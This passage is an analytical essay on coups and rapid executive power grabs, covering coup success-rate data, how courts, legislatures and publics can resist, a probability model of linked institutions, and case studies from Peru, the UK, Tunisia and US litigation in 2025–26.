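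Generals do better at coups than colonels, even though colonels have direct control of the soldiers, which suggests that moving troops quickly is not what matters most. Generals probably do better because other officers take their word that the army's leaders are behind the coup. The evidence is not conclusive, since generals also have more money, better information and easier access to the president. Albrecht and his colleagues sorted plotters by their place in the political elite instead of by rank alone, and they too found that insiders succeeded much more often.

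A recent attempt in Niger fits the pattern. On 29 August 2026, soldiers rebelled against the military government that had ruled since 2023 and fought loyal forces in the capital for several hours (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). They tried to take the presidential palace and the state television station, then retreated to the military base at the airport (allAfrica, *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey*, 2026). The rebels were young, and the mutiny ended in about 24 hours. But ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) also reported that Russian forces intervened, so the rebels' low rank may not have been the main reason they failed.

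### How often coups succeed, and how long they take

About half of all known coup attempts succeed. The most widely used list began with Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), and Powell still updates it. They include illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Between 1950 and 2017, 235 of 475 attempts succeeded, or 49%. A later version has 245 successes in 491 attempts.

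Other researchers get somewhat different results because they define coups differently. Albrecht and colleagues compared six datasets and found success rates from 40% to 51%. The newest large count, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. If these count as failures, the rate drops to 41%.

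Coup attempts fell from around a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

About half of known coup attempts succeed, but the odds for a particular group of officers may differ, because plotters who expect to fail mostly do not begin and some conspiracies never become known. The rate is also of almost no use for judging self-coups, because a president who overrides the courts is not trying to remove the sitting executive.

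These counts can't show how much speed helps. Powell and Thyne's list gives the date and outcome of each attempt, but not how many hours the plotters needed to gain control. The seven-day rule measures how long they kept power afterwards. Even a list of durations would be hard to interpret, because a coup that meets no resistance is over quickly, so fast coups would tend to succeed even if speed had no effect. To separate the effect of speed from that of weak resistance, a researcher would need to know how much support the plotters had before they moved.

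### Coups by a handful of soldiers

The best evidence that speed helps comes from coups whose plotters were far too few to win a battle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites three examples from De Bruin's 2020 book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. About 150 men overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

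Such small groups can succeed only if nearly everyone else stays out. Davidson and his colleagues suggest several reasons why soldiers might stay out, including fear of bloodshed, the belief that the coup is popular, and not understanding what is happening until it is too late. The last reason is close to what Boyd had in mind.

In February 1964, plotters in Gabon arrested President Léon M'ba and most of his ministers in one night without firing a shot. The senior officers stayed at home, and the public hardly reacted. Two days later, French troops put M'ba back in office. Davidson and colleagues, who date the coup to 1963, call it a success. Marshall codes it as a failure in *Conflict Trends in Africa*, and it would also count as a failure under the seven-day rule.

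The French troops could win by themselves, and their government had decided to restore M'ba, so they had no reason to care what Gabonese officers expected. Luttwak's requirement that a country be largely free of foreign control makes sense for the same reason.

In Ghana, the ten soldiers of 1981 acted for Jerry Rawlings, who had ruled for several months in 1979 and had a large following in the ranks. An unknown lieutenant with ten men would probably have seemed much less likely to win. De Bruin also observes, in a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, that plotters who coordinate extensively in advance may not need to move any troops visibly. Such a coup looks sudden to the public, although the plotters have already done the slow work of winning people over.

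All three examples also come from a list of coups that supposedly succeeded. If a hundred other groups of ten soldiers tried and failed, the Ghanaian case would show that a tiny force can win, but not that it has a good chance. De Bruin's cases still count against the view that plotters need a large part of the army on their side before they begin.

### When confusion helps and when it hurts

Boyd's method relies on ambiguity, but plotters who follow Singh's logic want almost every officer to believe the same simple story, that the old government has fallen and everyone else has accepted it. A completely confused officer might put the coup's chance of success at 50%. He will not resist, but he will not join either, and by the next morning the new rulers will need him to carry out orders, unless machines can replace him.

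Confusion helps the plotters most when it affects those who would otherwise publicly refuse to cooperate. If a president and his senior commanders cannot find out what is happening, they cannot tell the army that the government is still working. Officers elsewhere notice the silence and think the coup is more likely to succeed. Capturing the president can both disable the old command and give everyone visible proof of success. Coup handbooks have long recommended it, but *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) notes that researchers had not yet tested whether it makes success more likely.

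The attempt to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 failed on both counts. Orbach writes that many officers were at first impressed when the conspirators told them that the whole army had joined. But the conspirators had neither killed Hitler nor taken the radio stations. When propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of the plot's supporters began to desert.

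In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took a major television station and broadcast to the nation. But they failed to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who answered them on television through an aide's phone, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that some coups have failed even though the plotters controlled the media. De Bruin thinks social media has made it harder for either side to monopolise information, according to a Hamilton College account of her work on recent African coups. By 2016, Luttwak had also come to think that radio stations mattered less than they once did.

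The difference between the two mechanisms shows when the plotters themselves begin to doubt that they will win. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than their opponent Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Yeltsin and his allies convinced the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were leaving them. The plotters still had working headquarters and knew well enough what was happening in the streets, but they became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey. They stopped expecting to win and cancelled an attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

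Boyd's kind of speed can paralyse only an opponent who has to answer every move. Yeltsin needed just one refusal that soldiers would hear and believe before they committed themselves to the plotters.

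## How courts, legislatures and publics can resist without deciding quickly

Yeltsin did not have to answer each of the plotters' orders with one of his own, and courts, legislatures and publics often don't have to either. The first three of the five conditions for collapse are that the opponent depends on one decision centre, has to answer every move, and gains nothing by answering late. Whether an institution meets them depends on which of its powers it is using. A judge who can cancel a month of decrees in one ruling is much better placed to resist than a parliament that has to assemble a two-thirds majority while soldiers guard the door.

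### Freezing the situation

A lawsuit over a government's powers can take years, but a judge can sometimes stop the government within a day by issuing an interim order, which freezes the situation until the court can decide the case. In the United States, people who ask for one usually have to show that they will probably win, that they will otherwise suffer harm the court cannot repair later, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a short-term order before the government has replied.

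The judge still has to make one fairly small decision quickly. Suppose a president announces on Monday that he will dissolve the electoral commission on Friday. Courts might need a year to settle whether he has that power. On Wednesday the judge has to decide only whether the challengers have a good case and what the country would lose by waiting. If she freezes the dissolution, the commission stays in place during the year of argument, so the delay no longer helps the president.

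Authority is widely dispersed at this stage. The United States has more than 600 federal trial judgeships, and confusing one judge does not affect the others. But higher courts can put an interim order on hold, as they repeatedly did in the ballroom case. If a dispute reaches the Supreme Court, the judiciary has a single decision centre, where five votes control the outcome.

Governments can also use urgent procedures to their advantage. *Who Controls Constitutional Time?*, an essay on the Supreme Court's emergency orders, describes how the Trump administration came to use emergency applications as a standard strategy. It argues that the court helped make this strategy effective by speeding up its own work to preserve its authority. The essay traces this to February 2016, when the justices froze President Obama's main climate rule before any lower court had ruled on whether it was lawful.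 The challengers had pointed to an earlier rule on mercury, which most power plants had already obeyed by the time the court found fault with it. Freezing the climate rule prevented a repeat, but it also showed later governments how much they could gain from an urgent application.

### One late judgment against many fast acts

An unlawful act can be void from the start, meaning it never had legal force, even before a court ruled on it. In 1886 the US Supreme Court called an unconstitutional law "as inoperative as though it had never been passed".

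This doctrine can cancel the advantage of acting quickly. Suppose the attacker in the earlier worked example is a president, and his 84 moves in a week are all dismissals by an emergency ministry he created by decree on the first morning. If a court rules six months later that he had no power to create the ministry, all 84 dismissals lose their legal basis at once. If the ministry had worked ten times faster, the same ruling would remove the legal basis for 840. The court's workload depends on how many separate legal grounds the government relies on, so a careful plotter would spread his moves over several laws, though he would then need a plausible excuse under each of them.

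The doctrine can also influence people before any ruling. Someone who buys land that the new ministry has confiscated may later have to return it, which is a reason not to buy. Officials can apply the same reasoning without waiting for a court. *The Anti-Coup*, a handbook by Sharp and Jenkins on defending a society against coups, describes how the German central bank refused a request for money from Wolfgang Kapp's new government in 1920 because Kapp was not on the list of people who could sign for state funds. The bank's staff did not have to keep up with his decrees or work out who was winning.

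Courts do not apply the doctrine to everything, because people have to rely on official acts in the meantime. Judges often uphold routine decisions, such as issuing licences, by officials whose appointments later turn out to be defective. If a seizure succeeds, judges may accept it. In October 1958, within three weeks of a coup, Pakistan's Supreme Court held that a successful revolution creates its own legality. The court rejected that reasoning in 1972 and called a later military ruler a usurper, but only after he had lost power.

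### When a ruling comes too late or does too little

Sometimes a judge cannot rule because the case is moot, meaning that a ruling can no longer affect the people in it. If the police ban a march planned for Saturday and the hearing is the following Tuesday, the organisers have already lost their march. American courts make an exception for short disputes that are likely to recur, but a ruling under that exception can protect only later marches.

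In other cases the judge can rule but cannot repair the harm. The government can reinstate dismissed officials with back pay, but it cannot restore an informant's anonymity or an opposition party's lost final week of campaigning. A plotter who understands this will do the irreversible things first. Irreparable harm is part of the test for an interim order because judges are supposed to act early when a late judgment would be worthless.

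A ruling may also protect too few people. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for the whole country, and should limit their orders to what the people suing need. If the government unlawfully dismisses 1,000 people and ten of them sue, an order may cover only those ten, and the other 990 would need their own lawsuits or a group action. Courts that must handle cases one by one more closely resemble the defender whose backlog grows every day, although a higher court's ruling can still settle the legal question for everyone.

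Finally, the government may ignore the order. A US judge can fine or jail people who disobey, but the marshals who would arrest them belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. However quickly the judge rules, the effect of her order then depends on whether officials and soldiers expect each other to obey it, as in the coordination game.

### Legislatures that can refuse by doing nothing

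Some legislative powers take effect when legislators fail to act. The US government may spend only money that Congress has approved, and Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. In France, a state of emergency ends after 12 days unless parliament extends it. A US president needs the Senate's consent to appoint cabinet members, and can usually fill a vacant post with an acting official for only 210 days. In each case the leader needs a vote to get what he wants, so he gains nothing by confusing legislators so badly that they can't agree.

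Other powers require a majority to act, sometimes quickly. Congress can end a national emergency only by a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Removing a president also takes two thirds of the Senate.

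Suppose a legislature has 100 members, of whom 45 support the president and 55 oppose him. He declares an emergency, and his soldiers keep 15 opponents out of the building. If the emergency continues until 51 members vote to end it, he wins, because only 40 opponents can vote. But if it lapses unless 51 members vote to extend it, he loses even with the same 15 opponents kept out, because he has only 45 supporters.

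Small details of the rules also matter. If an extension needs only a majority of those present, the president wins by 45 to 40. But if the rules also require at least 51 members to be present, his opponents can stop him by walking out. A leader who acts quickly can prevent a majority from meeting, but speed doesn't gain him supporters. He might replace or frighten enough members to get 51 votes, but acting quickly isn't enough to do that.

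When a legislature refuses funds by not acting, the effect can be slow, because a government in the second month of its financial year may already have money for the next ten. The refusal also works only if officials treat it as binding. Otto von Bismarck governed Prussia from 1862 to 1866 without a budget approved by the lower house. Officials went on collecting taxes and paying the army, and after Prussia defeated Austria, the house approved his past spending.

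### Scheuerman's case that speed favours the executive

The American political theorist William Scheuerman has argued since the early 2000s that faster social and economic change strains constitutional government. His *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* begins with a 1935 observation by the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that industry had changed fastest, with politics well behind it and law even further behind.

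In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, Scheuerman applied this to the separation of powers. The executive was supposed to react quickly, and legislatures and courts to deliberate. When life speeds up, more problems seem to need an immediate reaction, so more of the work goes to the executive. For example, members of parliament who expect a law on financial trading to be out of date before they finish debating it may let a minister write the rules instead. In *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024), he compared the traditional arrangement to finely tuned "clockwork" that social acceleration disrupts. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* takes up his argument and warns of government by fiat, in which a few politicians around the executive push parliaments and courts aside for slowing things down.

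According to a review in Law & Liberty, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule believe that the age of the separation of powers is over and that the legally constrained executive is "a historical curiosity". Their reasons are that Congress hands its lawmaking power to executive agencies and that a president can respond to emergencies more quickly and resolutely than Congress can.

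On this view, legislators give their powers away over decades, usually for sensible reasons, and a plotter who later wins office can use them without confusing the legislature or breaking the law. This also weakens the defence by inaction. If parliament has permanently given the president the power to rule by decree in an emergency, he keeps it when parliament does nothing.

Scheuerman's argument is a good reason to doubt that legislatures still have all the protection their constitutions gave them. But it mostly concerns who makes ordinary decisions in a fast-changing society. An executive that makes most of those decisions may still need a judge, a central bank or a provincial government to go along with an unlawful decision. Legislators can also reduce the danger by putting an expiry date on every power they delegate, so that the executive has to ask again. They can take months to write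 such a law if they do it before a crisis.

### Publics that refuse without a signal

Sharp and Jenkins base their defence on the plotters' need for obedience after seizing buildings. Even if nobody resists, plotters need time to bring the civil service, police, courts and local governments under their control. Until then, people can weaken them by refusing to recognise them as the government and refusing to work for them.

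Sharp and Jenkins want a society to agree in advance on which events should trigger resistance, such as an attempt to abolish the legislature, impose a new constitution or censor the press. People who know these triggers can begin to resist even if the plotters have arrested every leader and cut communications. Iran's missile commanders could keep fighting without orders for much the same reason. A public prepared in this way does not depend on one decision centre and doesn't have to answer every decree separately.

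People helped defeat the 1961 revolt in Algiers by withholding cooperation, and they did not have to act faster than the generals who led it. French officers had seized the city in April to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Loyal crews flew two thirds of the transport planes out of the rebels' reach, and other pilots pretended that their aircraft had broken down. Soldiers stayed in their barracks, civil servants hid documents, and orders and files went missing. De Gaulle helped by broadcasting an order, heard in Algeria, that forbade soldiers to obey the rebels. The revolt collapsed within five days, and probably three people died.

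Such cases show that this defence can work, but not how often. Sharp and Jenkins chose three successes (Berlin in 1920, Algiers in 1961 and Moscow in 1991) and acknowledge that similar resistance has failed elsewhere. They think coups are usually weakest in the first hours and days, and that plotters who survive for a few weeks will probably have gained some acceptance. By then people cannot refuse all cooperation, because they have to keep their own society running. Sharp and Jenkins advise them to resist on a few important points instead, such as teachers refusing to use propaganda or police failing to find people they are supposed to arrest.

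### Opposition that nobody can see

A public that seems to have accepted a new ruler may still turn on him later. Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. A government can therefore look secure and then lose its support after a slight increase in visible opposition. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part in them.

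Ten clerks in a ministry might all dislike the new ruler but differ in how many colleagues must refuse his orders before they will. If the first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on, all ten end up refusing. If the second clerk is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues, only the first refuses, and the ruler appears to have nine loyal officials.

A fast seizure may prevent the first refusal, perhaps because the plotters arrest the clerk most willing to refuse. But it does not change what the other clerks want, and a small event months later can lead them to refuse. The plotters may not see this coming, because people are hiding the opinions the plotters would need to measure. Kuran's theory gives defenders little to plan with either, because it explains why such revolts surprise everyone and so cannot be used to predict when one will begin, or whether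 one ever will.

### How long civil resistance takes

The best-known data on late resistance come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a full success if it achieved its aims within a year of its peak and had clearly helped to cause the result. Nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely as violent ones to succeed at least partly. The data leave out military coups, and most of the campaigns opposed established governments or occupiers. The data are therefore better evidence of what people can do after a seizure has succeeded than of what they can do on its first night.

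Nonviolent campaigns are slow compared with a coup. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* reports on a study, led by Ilker Kalin, of 381 campaigns between 1945 and 2013. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 30% succeeded within a year and 51% within three years, compared with 9% and 13% of the violent ones. About four in ten of the nonviolent campaigns that won within three years took more than a year.

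But *A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson 2018), which analysed 250 campaigns, found that nonviolent ones became less likely to succeed as time went on, because participants dropped out and soldiers became less likely to defect. *With age comes wisdom* adds that campaigns with very different kinds of participants need time to build trust and organise. So some movements may need a year to become effective, and lose supporters throughout that year. Late public resistance is still useful, but usually less so the longer it takes.

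Civil resistance has also become less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) reported that 51% of nonviolent campaigns since 1900 had succeeded. The rate reached 65% in the 1990s but fell below 34% after 2010. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay) dates the decline from 2001, and Chenoweth later found the lowest success rates in more than a century. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That does not fit with about a third of campaigns succeeding, so the lab probably counts a different set of movements.

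Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves explain more of the decline. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. More than half of the recent nonviolent movements had a violent fringe, compared with about a third before 2010.

Movements have also become faster, since social media lets them fill a square at short notice. But Chenoweth argues that movements organised this way are worse at planning, negotiating and sustaining pressure. They rely too much on demonstrations, whereas strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Many other things changed in the same decade, so the data can't prove that quick organising caused the failures, but they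 do suggest that speeding up won't necessarily make a public more effective.

### Twenty bodies with a 10% chance each

Suppose that a seizure has to get past 20 bodies, including courts, a central bank, regional governments and trade unions. Each has only a 10% chance of blocking it, and each acts independently. The chance that none of them does is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

If plotters face 20 bodies that each have an independent 10% chance of stopping them, they would succeed 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the time, even though each body will probably fail. If they move fast enough to halve each body's chance to 5%, they would succeed 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the time. That is roughly three times as often, but they would still probably lose.

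The protection shrinks if the bodies are linked. Suppose all 20 wait for the supreme court to declare the seizure unlawful, and there is a 50% chance it will do so in time. If it does, each body has a 20% chance of blocking the seizure. If it doesn't, none of them acts. Each body's overall chance is still 10%, but the seizure now succeeds about 51% of the time, because there is a 50% chance that no body acts.

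Or suppose the bodies act independently but all rely on the same police force to enforce their decisions, and the police have a 50% chance of doing so. The seizure then succeeds about 56% of the time. Adding more courts would barely help, because even a thousand could not get the plotters' chance of success below 50%.

| How the 20 bodies are linked | Chance that the seizure succeeds |
|---|---|
| All independent | 12% |
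| All rely on one signal | 51% |
| All rely on one enforcer | 56% |
| Four groups of five, each group acting as one | 66% |
| All rely on one signal and one enforcer | 75% |
| All copy a single body | 90% |

The 10% and 50% are invented, and real bodies differ greatly in power. The calculation also assumes that one refusal is enough. If three of the 20 bodies must refuse to stop the plotters, the plotters succeed about 68% of the time even when all the bodies are independent. The order of the rows is more informative than the exact numbers. A plotter in this example gains more by capturing the shared signal or the shared enforcer than by acting fast enough to halve each body's chance of refusing. A country with many courts, parties and newspapers may therefore be less safe than their number suggests if one telephone call could silence many of them.

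### Waiting for someone else to act

Even fully independent bodies may fail to resist a seizure of power because each leaves the job to another. Judges may say the dispute belongs to the legislature, while legislators say it is before the courts. Civil servants may wait for a ruling, and the public may wait for a politician to act. Each may have a respectable reason, but the delay gives the plotters more time.

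Game theorists study this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one body can block the seizure, and that every body would gain 2 if someone did. The one that acts pays a cost of 1, perhaps because the plotters will punish it if they can. Each would rather act than see the seizure succeed, but would prefer someone else to do it. If all the bodies are alike and cannot coordinate, they settle into acting with the probability that makes each of them indifferent between acting and waiting. With *n* bodies,

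chance that nobody acts = (1/2)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

With two bodies, each acts half the time, and the chance that neither acts is 25%. With 20, each acts less than 4% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 48%. In the first row of the table, adding bodies lowered the chance that nobody would act, because each body's chance of acting stayed at 10% however many there were.

Real institutions are not interchangeable, which makes them safer than this. A judge who receives a proper application generally has to rule on it. A bank official who holds the list of approved signatures cannot leave the check to a trade union. Sharp and Jenkins's list of agreed triggers, together with specific duties for civil servants, journalists and transport workers, would also reduce waiting for others to act, because people would know in advance when they should act themselves.

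This works only if people recognise the trigger when it comes. If abolishing the legislature is on the list of triggers, a president who does so has an obvious reason to call it a recess.

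## Cases of rapid executive action and how long institutions took to answer

When a leader abolishes a legislature but calls it a recess, people are unsure whether to resist. Pedro Castillo, the president of Peru, made his intention clear when he announced on television on 7 December 2022 that he was dissolving Congress. Congress removed him from office about two hours later. Kais Saied, the president of Tunisia, carried out a similar project over a year without being stopped.

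These cases are easier to compare with a record of when the leader acted, when someone first responded effectively, and what nobody could undo by then. A ruling that a higher court suspends before anyone obeys it does not count as an effective response.

### Peru: about two hours

Congress had planned to debate Castillo's impeachment, its third attempt in 16 months, at three o'clock that afternoon. Shortly before noon he declared an emergency government. He said he would rule by decree, impose a night curfew, reorganise the courts and prosecution service, and hold elections for a new Congress that would write a constitution. Peru's constitution lets a president dissolve Congress only after Congress has rejected two cabinets, which it had not done.

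Castillo's plan looked like a parallel attack because he had moved against several institutions in one speech, but he had sent no soldiers to Congress or the courts. His ministers began to resign almost at once. The head of the Constitutional Court called the speech a coup and reminded Peruvians that under their constitution nobody owes obedience to a usurper. The armed forces and police jointly refused to support him.

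Members of Peru's Congress brought their vote forward and removed President Pedro Castillo by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions, when 87 votes were needed. Castillo's police escort detained him on the way to the Mexican embassy, and his vice-president, Dina Boluarte, took office that afternoon. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison.

Peru's Congress could respond quickly because its members were already in Lima to debate Castillo's removal. South Korean legislators who could reach their chamber similarly voted down martial law within three hours in December 2024. In Peru, Castillo's lawyers later argued that Congress had skipped steps in its own procedure. Many of his supporters rejected the result, and about 50 people died in the protests that followed.

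In April 1992 an earlier Peruvian president, Alberto Fujimori, also announced on television that he was dissolving Congress. The army supported him, its troops surrounded the building, and polls showed that most Peruvians approved. He stayed in office until 2000. The two presidents acted at about the same speed, so speed cannot explain why only Fujimori succeeded.

### The United Kingdom: two weeks

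In August 2019, Boris Johnson's government intended to leave the European Union by 31 October, with or without an agreement. On 28 August the Queen, on his advice, approved a prorogation, which ends a session of Parliament and stops both houses from meeting. Prorogations are routine but usually last only a few days. This one began in the early hours of 10 September and would have lasted until 14 October.

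The English High Court rejected a challenge to the prorogation because it considered the matter political and not for judges, while Scotland's highest civil court found the prorogation unlawful. On 24 September, 14 days after the prorogation began, all 11 justices hearing the case in the UK Supreme Court held that it was unlawful and void. Since Parliament had never legally stopped sitting, nobody had to recall it, and the House of Commons met the next day. Bills that would have died with the session survived, but members had lost two weeks of debate and questions to ministers.

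Johnson said he profoundly disagreed with the judgment, but he obeyed it. No soldier or police officer had to choose a side.

A faster prorogation would have helped Boris Johnson in 2019. He announced it on 28 August but started it in September, which gave his opponents 13 days. Members returned from their summer break on 3 September and by 9 September had passed the law that later forced him to ask the EU to delay Brexit. If Parliament had closed on 28 August, while members were away, they could not have passed it then. The Supreme Court might still have reopened Parliament before 31 October, but members would have had far less time to legislate.

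### Tunisia: no effective answer

On 25 July 2021, after a day of protests over the economy and the pandemic, Saied dismissed his prime minister, suspended parliament for 30 days and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. He relied on an emergency article of the constitution, although that article required parliament to remain in session. Crowds celebrated in the streets. When the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, tried to enter the parliament building that night, soldiers kept him out.

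A constitutional court could have ended the emergency after 30 days, but Tunisia did not have one. The 2014 constitution required the court, but parties in parliament had argued for years about whom to appoint. A few months before the suspension, Saied had refused to sign a bill that would have made the appointments easier.

His later moves came weeks or months apart. He extended the suspension indefinitely in August 2021 and gave himself wide powers to rule by decree in September. In February 2022 he dissolved the council that protected judges' independence. More than half the members of parliament met online on 30 March and voted to cancel his emergency measures. He dissolved parliament the same day, and prosecutors began to investigate the members who had taken part. In June he dismissed 57 judges. An administrative court suspended most of those dismissals in August, but the government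 did not reinstate the judges.

On 25 July 2022, a year after the first move, Tunisians approved a new constitution that gave the president much more power. Only about 30% of voters took part. In September, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Saied's decrees had violated Tunisians' rights. It told the state to return to constitutional democracy within two years, but the government did not comply.

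Saied's opponents had plenty of time to work out what he was doing. Confusion played some part in the first days, since a 30-day suspension of parliament might have been temporary, but after that they mostly lacked the power to stop him. Parliament took eight months to hold its vote, and by then he had the army's support, the power to rule by decree and a weakened judiciary.

### Executive orders and lawsuits in the United States

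The American cases of 2025 and 2026 were disputes over the powers of an elected government. Trump had won the presidency, Congress and the courts continued to meet, and he won many of the lawsuits. The cases still help in judging the argument about tempo, because his administration acted on many fronts at once and the court records give dates.

Trump signed 26 executive orders on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term (Thrower, 2026, *Trump uses executive orders to expand power*), and 46 by the end of that month (Ballotpedia, *Trump issued five executive orders in May*). States United Democracy Center's *Executive (Dis)Order* counts 292 by 22 October 2026. Barack Obama signed 276 and George W. Bush 291, each in eight years. The total is a rough measure because an order may close an agency or only ask for a report.

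Trump signed executive orders much less often after the opening weeks of his term, going from almost four a day in January 2025 to five in the whole of May 2026. The American air campaign against Iran also slowed after its first day. Preparation may explain both patterns, since Trump's aides had spent years planning those opening weeks.

His opponents sued at a steadier rate. Charalambous's *Trump administration hit with over 100 lawsuits since inauguration* (2025) reported the first hundred cases by 6 March, and ABC7 Chicago's *220 lawsuits in 100 days* reported at least 220 by the end of April. Goodman's *Milestone Crossed* (2026) announced on 19 November that the legal site Just Security had counted 1,000, or about 1.5 new cases a day over 22 months. Divided evenly, the 1,000 cases would come to fewer than two for each of the more than 600 federal trial judgeships. A few courts, such as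 the one in Washington, received far more than their share, but the caseload did not paralyse the trial courts.

EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026) reports that, by Just Security's count, challengers had obtained relief in 66% of the cases with a ruling. That figure includes temporary orders, and challengers may have picked the cases they were most likely to win. The administration did better in disputes about the structure and staff of the government, winning 51% of them. These disputes matter most to the argument about seizing a state because they decide who controls its offices.

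The Trump administration has done best in the Supreme Court. Above the Law, a legal news site that is strongly critical of Trump, puts his success rate at 41% in trial courts, 45% in appeals courts and 84% in the Supreme Court. The government chooses which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, presumably those it expects to reverse, so it would not necessarily win 84% of all its cases there. Still, a challenger who wins quickly in a trial court may later lose in a higher court.

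### The two sides' arguments about the pace

The administration presents its speed as a way of keeping its promises. The White House's *365 WINS IN 365 DAYS* (2026) said Trump had returned to office with a "resounding mandate", and its *Trump Administration Delivers Record-Setting Results Through Executive Action* (2026) credited him with historic results in 21 months. His lawyers argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he may direct and dismiss the officials who use it. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance wrote that judges "aren't allowed to control the executive's legitimate power".

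Supporters also object to how quickly judges rule. RedState's *Federal Judges' Rapid-Fire Rulings Against Trump Admin Are Unlike Anything Seen Before* (2025) complained that liberal judges were setting aside crowded dockets to rush through politically motivated cases. A judge who hears an emergency request may have only a few hours to read the arguments, and the Supreme Court has often disagreed with the resulting decision.

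The States United Democracy Center, which supports state officials who challenge the administration, argues that Trump repeatedly exceeded his authority even though his party controlled both houses of Congress and could have passed laws. Justin Levitt, a law professor, told ABC News that the administration could probably have achieved much of what it wanted lawfully, but had breached legal limits instead. On this view, speed also hurt the administration, because it gave judges grounds to block policies that a slower government might have kept.

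Some critics wanted the courts to move even faster. In *Lawsuits are piling up, but victories are few*, atomtabloid (2026) accused slow judges of helping Trump's agenda. Both complaints can be right, because a court may issue an emergency order in a day but take a year or more to reach a final decision in the same case.

### How quickly judges gave a first order

When challengers persuaded a judge that the matter was urgent, the first order usually came within days. In February 2025 the administration capped payments to research institutions for the overheads of medical research. Twenty-two states, along with universities and health care systems, sued on a Monday, and Polantz, Sneed and Herb reported for CNN that a federal judge had blocked the cut by midnight.

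Just Security's tracker lists dates for five lawsuits against Trump's use of the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law on deporting citizens of a hostile country. Judges issued an order on the day of filing in two cases, after two days in another, and after three days in a fourth. In the fifth, the earliest order listed came after 23 days. These times are probably shorter than in a typical case because people might have been on a plane by the next morning.

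Many early requests for emergency orders failed. Fox News pointed to the need to prove immediate harm, which is difficult when a policy has barely begun. A judge who refuses an emergency order may still rule for the challengers later, but the government can continue the policy until then.

A court's first order may also have little effect. The Federalist's *Here's a Rundown of the Court Fights the Trump Administration Has Won* (2025) lists an order to reinstate 16,000 dismissed federal employees, which the Supreme Court put on hold. Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker*, which concentrates on national security, lists 19 cases in which the Supreme Court suspended or cancelled lower-court orders and only two in which it upheld an order against the administration.

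### Deportations in March and April 2025

On 14 March 2025, Trump signed a proclamation that used the Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelans the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Five detainees sued early the next morning, before the White House had published the proclamation. That evening, Judge James Boasberg told the government from the bench to stop the removals and bring back any planes in the air. Two planes had left about an hour earlier, a third took off shortly after he issued a written order, and all three went on to El Salvador.

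Boasberg ruled in less than a day, but the government acted slightly faster. Its lawyers argued that his spoken order did not bind it, that his authority did not reach planes outside American airspace, and that nobody on the third plane was being removed solely under the proclamation. On 7 April the Supreme Court cancelled his orders, ruling that the detainees should have sued where they were held. It also said that detainees must receive notice and a chance to challenge their removal. The men already in El Salvador stayed in a high-security prison for four months, until a prisoner exchange sent them to Venezuela in July. At the end of the year, Boasberg was still examining whether officials had acted in contempt of court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Faces Court Battles on Troops, Immigration in 2026* (2025).

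Officials mistakenly put Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran, on the third plane, although an immigration judge had forbidden his removal to El Salvador. In April the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate his release. He returned to the United States in June, 83 days after the flight. Courts could therefore help reverse a deportation, but only slowly and with the government's cooperation.

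The April case began when officials in Texas told another group of Venezuelans that they would soon be deported under the same proclamation. Their lawyers went to three levels of court on Good Friday, 18 April. Shortly before one o'clock the next morning, the Supreme Court ordered the government not to remove them until further notice, and the government obeyed. On 16 May the court extended the order, finding that about 24 hours' notice was not enough. Because the men were still in Texas, a later ruling could restore anything they had lost.

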